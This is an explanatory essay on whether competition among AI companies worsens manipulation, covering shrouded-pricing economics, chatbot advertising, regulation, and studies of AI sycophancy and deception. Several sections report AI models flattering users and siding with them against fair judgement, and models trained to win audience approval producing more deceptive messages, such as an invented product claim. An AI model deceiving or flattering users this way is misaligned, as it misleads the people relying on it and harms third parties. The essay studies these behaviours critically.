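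A less demanding test could help decide which systems to compare. Tieman and Markou compress two models' answers together and measure how much space this saves, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. After they corrected for the mix of characters in the text, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest and concerned factual mistakes, so the test could guide an audit of influence but couldn't replace one.

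The full audit would be expensive. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, researchers would need about 2,450 people per assistant on each topic to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two assistants. They would need fewer if they adjusted for people's earlier answers. They would also have to repeat the work when companies released new models, since two systems that differ this year could be trained on the same data next year.

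## Can competition itself make manipulation worse?

Rival AI systems can push people in the same direction because they learned from similar text, or because the same manipulative tactic is profitable for all the companies that run them. In the second case, a company that refuses to use the tactic may lose customers to companies that use it, so competition can spread the tactic instead of exposing it.

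### Why a rival may keep quiet about a trick

Hotel pricing is one example of how competition can make manipulation worse. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) imagine a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but during their stay they spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so Hilton just breaks even.

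An honest chain called Transparent could charge $100, make its extras free, and warn people about Hilton's extra charges. But a guest who hears the warning can still book at Hilton and avoid those charges, for example by bringing her own phone. In the table, this inconvenience is assumed to be as bad for her as paying $10.

| | Total cost at Hilton | Total cost at Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Guest who ignores extras when booking | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
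| Guest who has heard the warning | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

Transparent's campaign saves Hilton's guests $10 each, but none of them switches to Transparent. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching customers about a trick makes them less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught them.

The trick works only if enough guests fall for it, because their spending on extras pays for the cheap rooms. If a share s of guests buy the extras, Hilton breaks even at a room price of 100 − 20s dollars, and an informed guest's total cost is 110 − 20s. That is below Transparent's $100 only when s is above one half. More generally, the share of naive guests has to exceed the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras. If 80% of guests are naive, the room costs $84 and an informed guest's total is $94, so she still does better at Hilton. If only 30%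 are naive, the room costs $94 and her total is $104, so Transparent can win her business by telling the truth.

In this model, neither more hotels nor free advertising gets rid of the hidden charges. Competition does lower room prices, which stops Hilton from profiting from those charges.

It seems realistic that a large share of customers are naive. Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which about half of bank customers said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. In another study, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although ink can cost ten times as much as the printer itself.

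Exposing a rival's manipulation benefits the exposer when the person warned then does what the exposer wants. A judge who learns that the prosecutor's evidence is misleading acquits, as the defence lawyer wanted. But a hotel guest who learns about Hilton's extras still stays at Hilton, so the rival who warned them doesn't gain a customer. Sceptics who expect rivals to expose each other's manipulation are assuming that markets are more like the courtroom than the hotel example.

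Customers also learn to spot tricks from experience, and consumer magazines earn money by warning people about them. But new customers keep arriving, firms invent new charges, and advisers have their own interests. Gabaix and Laibson note that personal finance magazines tend to recommend actively managing investments, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazines.

### Phishing for Phools

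The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a broader version of the argument in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. If exploiting a human weakness is unusually profitable, they argue, some business will do it, just as some business will meet a real need.

Shiller told ProMarket that competition strengthens the pressure to manipulate customers, because a business with thin margins can't afford not to. For example, suppose firms earn $5 per customer and a trick brings in another $6. If competition forces firms to pass the $6 on as lower prices, a firm that doesn't use the trick loses $1 per customer.

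In an interview published by the IMF (2015), Akerlof gives the example of the agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In earlier decades, clients who requested ratings wanted accurate ones and didn't leave over a low one. Once finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, but the investors who relied on the ratings kept trusting them.

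*Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply to the book, finds that honest traders can have an advantage in some circumstances. The ratings case suggests that one condition that matters is whether the customer who chooses the agency also needs its ratings to be accurate.

A chatbot user sometimes resembles a company shopping for a rating, because she chooses who judges her conduct. When she asks a chatbot whether she was in the right in an argument with her sister, much of the harm from a flattering answer may fall on her sister.

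### What happens when AI models train to win?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them more deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In the version shown below, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

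GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. A success rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task and model | Success against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
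| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. After training, one model described a watch case in its pitch as made of silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

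El and Zou report these changes mainly as relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. That figure is correct, but the rise is from about 1 post in 60 to about 1 in 21. Their summary also pairs some gains in success with increases in deception that came from a different model or training method.

The simulated audience is a serious limitation. Its members never received the product, so they couldn't regret buying it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. No rival pointed out false claims either. The experiment therefore shows what competition for approval does without the safeguards that sceptics' arguments rely on.

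El and Zou tested one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training added only about one deceptive pitch in 300, far too few to explain that preference. The trained model mostly won by writing more appealing pitches, and the extra deception looks like a by-product. That is still worrying, because a company that tracked only its sales would see them improve without noticing the added deception.

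### Is flattery a product of competition?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post tested, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

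The flattery made people surer they were right and less willing to repair conflicts, but it also made them more eager to use the chatbot again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, and conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and that people in small pre-release tests had seemed to like the update. Publicity led to a quick correction, but the flattery was extreme enough that users were posting screenshots of it as jokes.

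*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that competition will keep making chatbots more sycophantic. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

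In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 SD, and made their answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Even a more sycophantic chatbot didn't leave them further apart than deciding alone did. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

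Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. When the researchers put the same requests to 54 other models from eight companies, all were sycophantic, but sycophancy showed no significant upward trend since 2024.

These results and those of Cheng and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models with a less sycophantic one, and people preferred the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary commercial level of sycophancy with a higher one, and people preferred the ordinary level. Companies may have already found roughly the amount of sycophancy that users like best. Competition would then keep sycophancy near that level, without making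 it much worse or getting rid of it.

The harm flattery does probably also depends on the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that it may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved, and someone deciding how to invest has less pride at stake than someone who has just fallen out with a friend.

Flattery pushes each user towards what they already think, so its effects may not show up in average opinion. One American voter who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT called it "kind of a people pleaser", according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026).

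### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By 26 March they were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to PPC Land. By the end of August the rate had reached $1 billion a year and ads were running in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The August rate is still less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, but it is ten times the March rate.

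OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT says. It chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, other information from their use of ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first ads looked "harmless enough" but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In October, it confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

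A free chatbot with ads is much like Hilton's $80 room. Users who respond to the ads subsidize everyone else. A user who learns to ignore the ads still gets the chatbot for free, so a rival that sells an ad-free chatbot may gain little by warning her about them. Anthropic still ran Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 mocking ads in chatbots, and promised to keep its own chatbot, Claude, ad-free.

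If advertisers could pay to change what ChatGPT recommended, a user couldn't avoid the harm just by skipping the ads. A credible warning about slanted answers would give her a much better reason to leave than labelled ads do. Competition should therefore discourage secret slants more than it discourages labelled ads, provided that somebody can detect the slants.

### Which interests do rival AI companies share?

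Competing AI companies cancel out each other's influence only when they push users in opposite directions, so it matters which goals they share. The obvious candidates are getting users to spend more time and money, rely more on AI, and support lighter regulation, though companies don't share these goals equally.

Companies that sell ads and companies that sell subscriptions have somewhat opposed interests. A company that sells ads earns more when people chat longer and buy more. One that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind every extra answer, so it wants users to renew but may not want them to chat for hours.

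AI companies have something closer to a common interest in people relying on AI, since hardly any of them gain when people ask a friend instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments comparing an AI system that affirmed users' views with one that stayed neutral. If other people come to seem like hard work, switching to a rival chatbot won't help much, because the rival will probably be agreeable too.

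AI models may also favour AI-made content without any company intending it. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that when models chose between a product described by a person and one described by an AI system, they picked the AI-described product more often than people did. If shopping assistants share this preference, sellers will have to use AI to write their descriptions or lose sales. Whether chatbots also tell people to rely on AI would need a separate test.

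Technology companies sometimes disagree about regulation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that made leading AI developers publish their safety plans, while trade groups representing other technology companies opposed it. But some rules, such as a tax on chatbot use, would cost every AI company money and give them all a reason to oppose it. A voter who asked several chatbots about such a tax could not count on competition between their makers to protect her from manipulation.

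### What could stop the race?

Reputation gives companies a reason not to manipulate users. OpenAI calls users' trust its "North Star", and it would probably lose far more than $1 per user if people learned that advertisers could buy its answers. Reputation does less to limit flattery, because flattered users tend to trust the chatbot more.

Paid subscriptions remove some of the temptation to manipulate users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* says that ads appear only on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Free users can turn ads off but have to give something up in return, according to TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*. People who can't or won't pay therefore get less protection.

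Paying customers can want flattery as well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for subscribers. Subscriptions give a company reason to offer what customers will pay for, even when it isn't good for them.

Some users leave after bad experiences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped consulting AI about emotional matters because of its flattery. They had tried settings meant to reduce the flattery, but these seemed to make the model less intelligent. Many believed the flattery was a deliberate business decision. But users can only leave over problems they notice. Ghosh and colleagues describe people who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field but still trust it in fields where they can't check its answers.

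Independent testers could notice some of these biases for users. They can measure sycophancy fairly easily by describing the same decision twice, leaning a different way each time, and counting the arguments a chatbot gives on each side, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for 54 models. Outside researchers have also begun to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Test scores would help honest companies most if published where people choose a chatbot, since a user who learns about a bias only afterwards may stay and try to allow for it.

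### Legal limits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. Regulators could well fine a company whose chatbot secretly talked people out of their savings, but probably not one whose chatbot made millions of people slightly too sure of themselves.

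In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. El and Zou argue that the invented claim about silicone could break this law. It is relatively easy to prove that a claim about a product is false, but flattery and selective emphasis may involve no false claim.

Disclosure rules are another option, but Gabaix and Laibson report that these rules have had only mixed success with credit cards and mortgages. They also warn that capping the price of extras could do unintended harm.

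Rules that bind every firm have an advantage over appeals to conscience, because a firm that gives up a trick doesn't lose customers to rivals that still use it. Hilton breaks even with or without the overpriced extras, so banning them would cost it nothing if other hotels had to obey the ban too. Informed guests would lose out, because they would have to pay $100 for their rooms.
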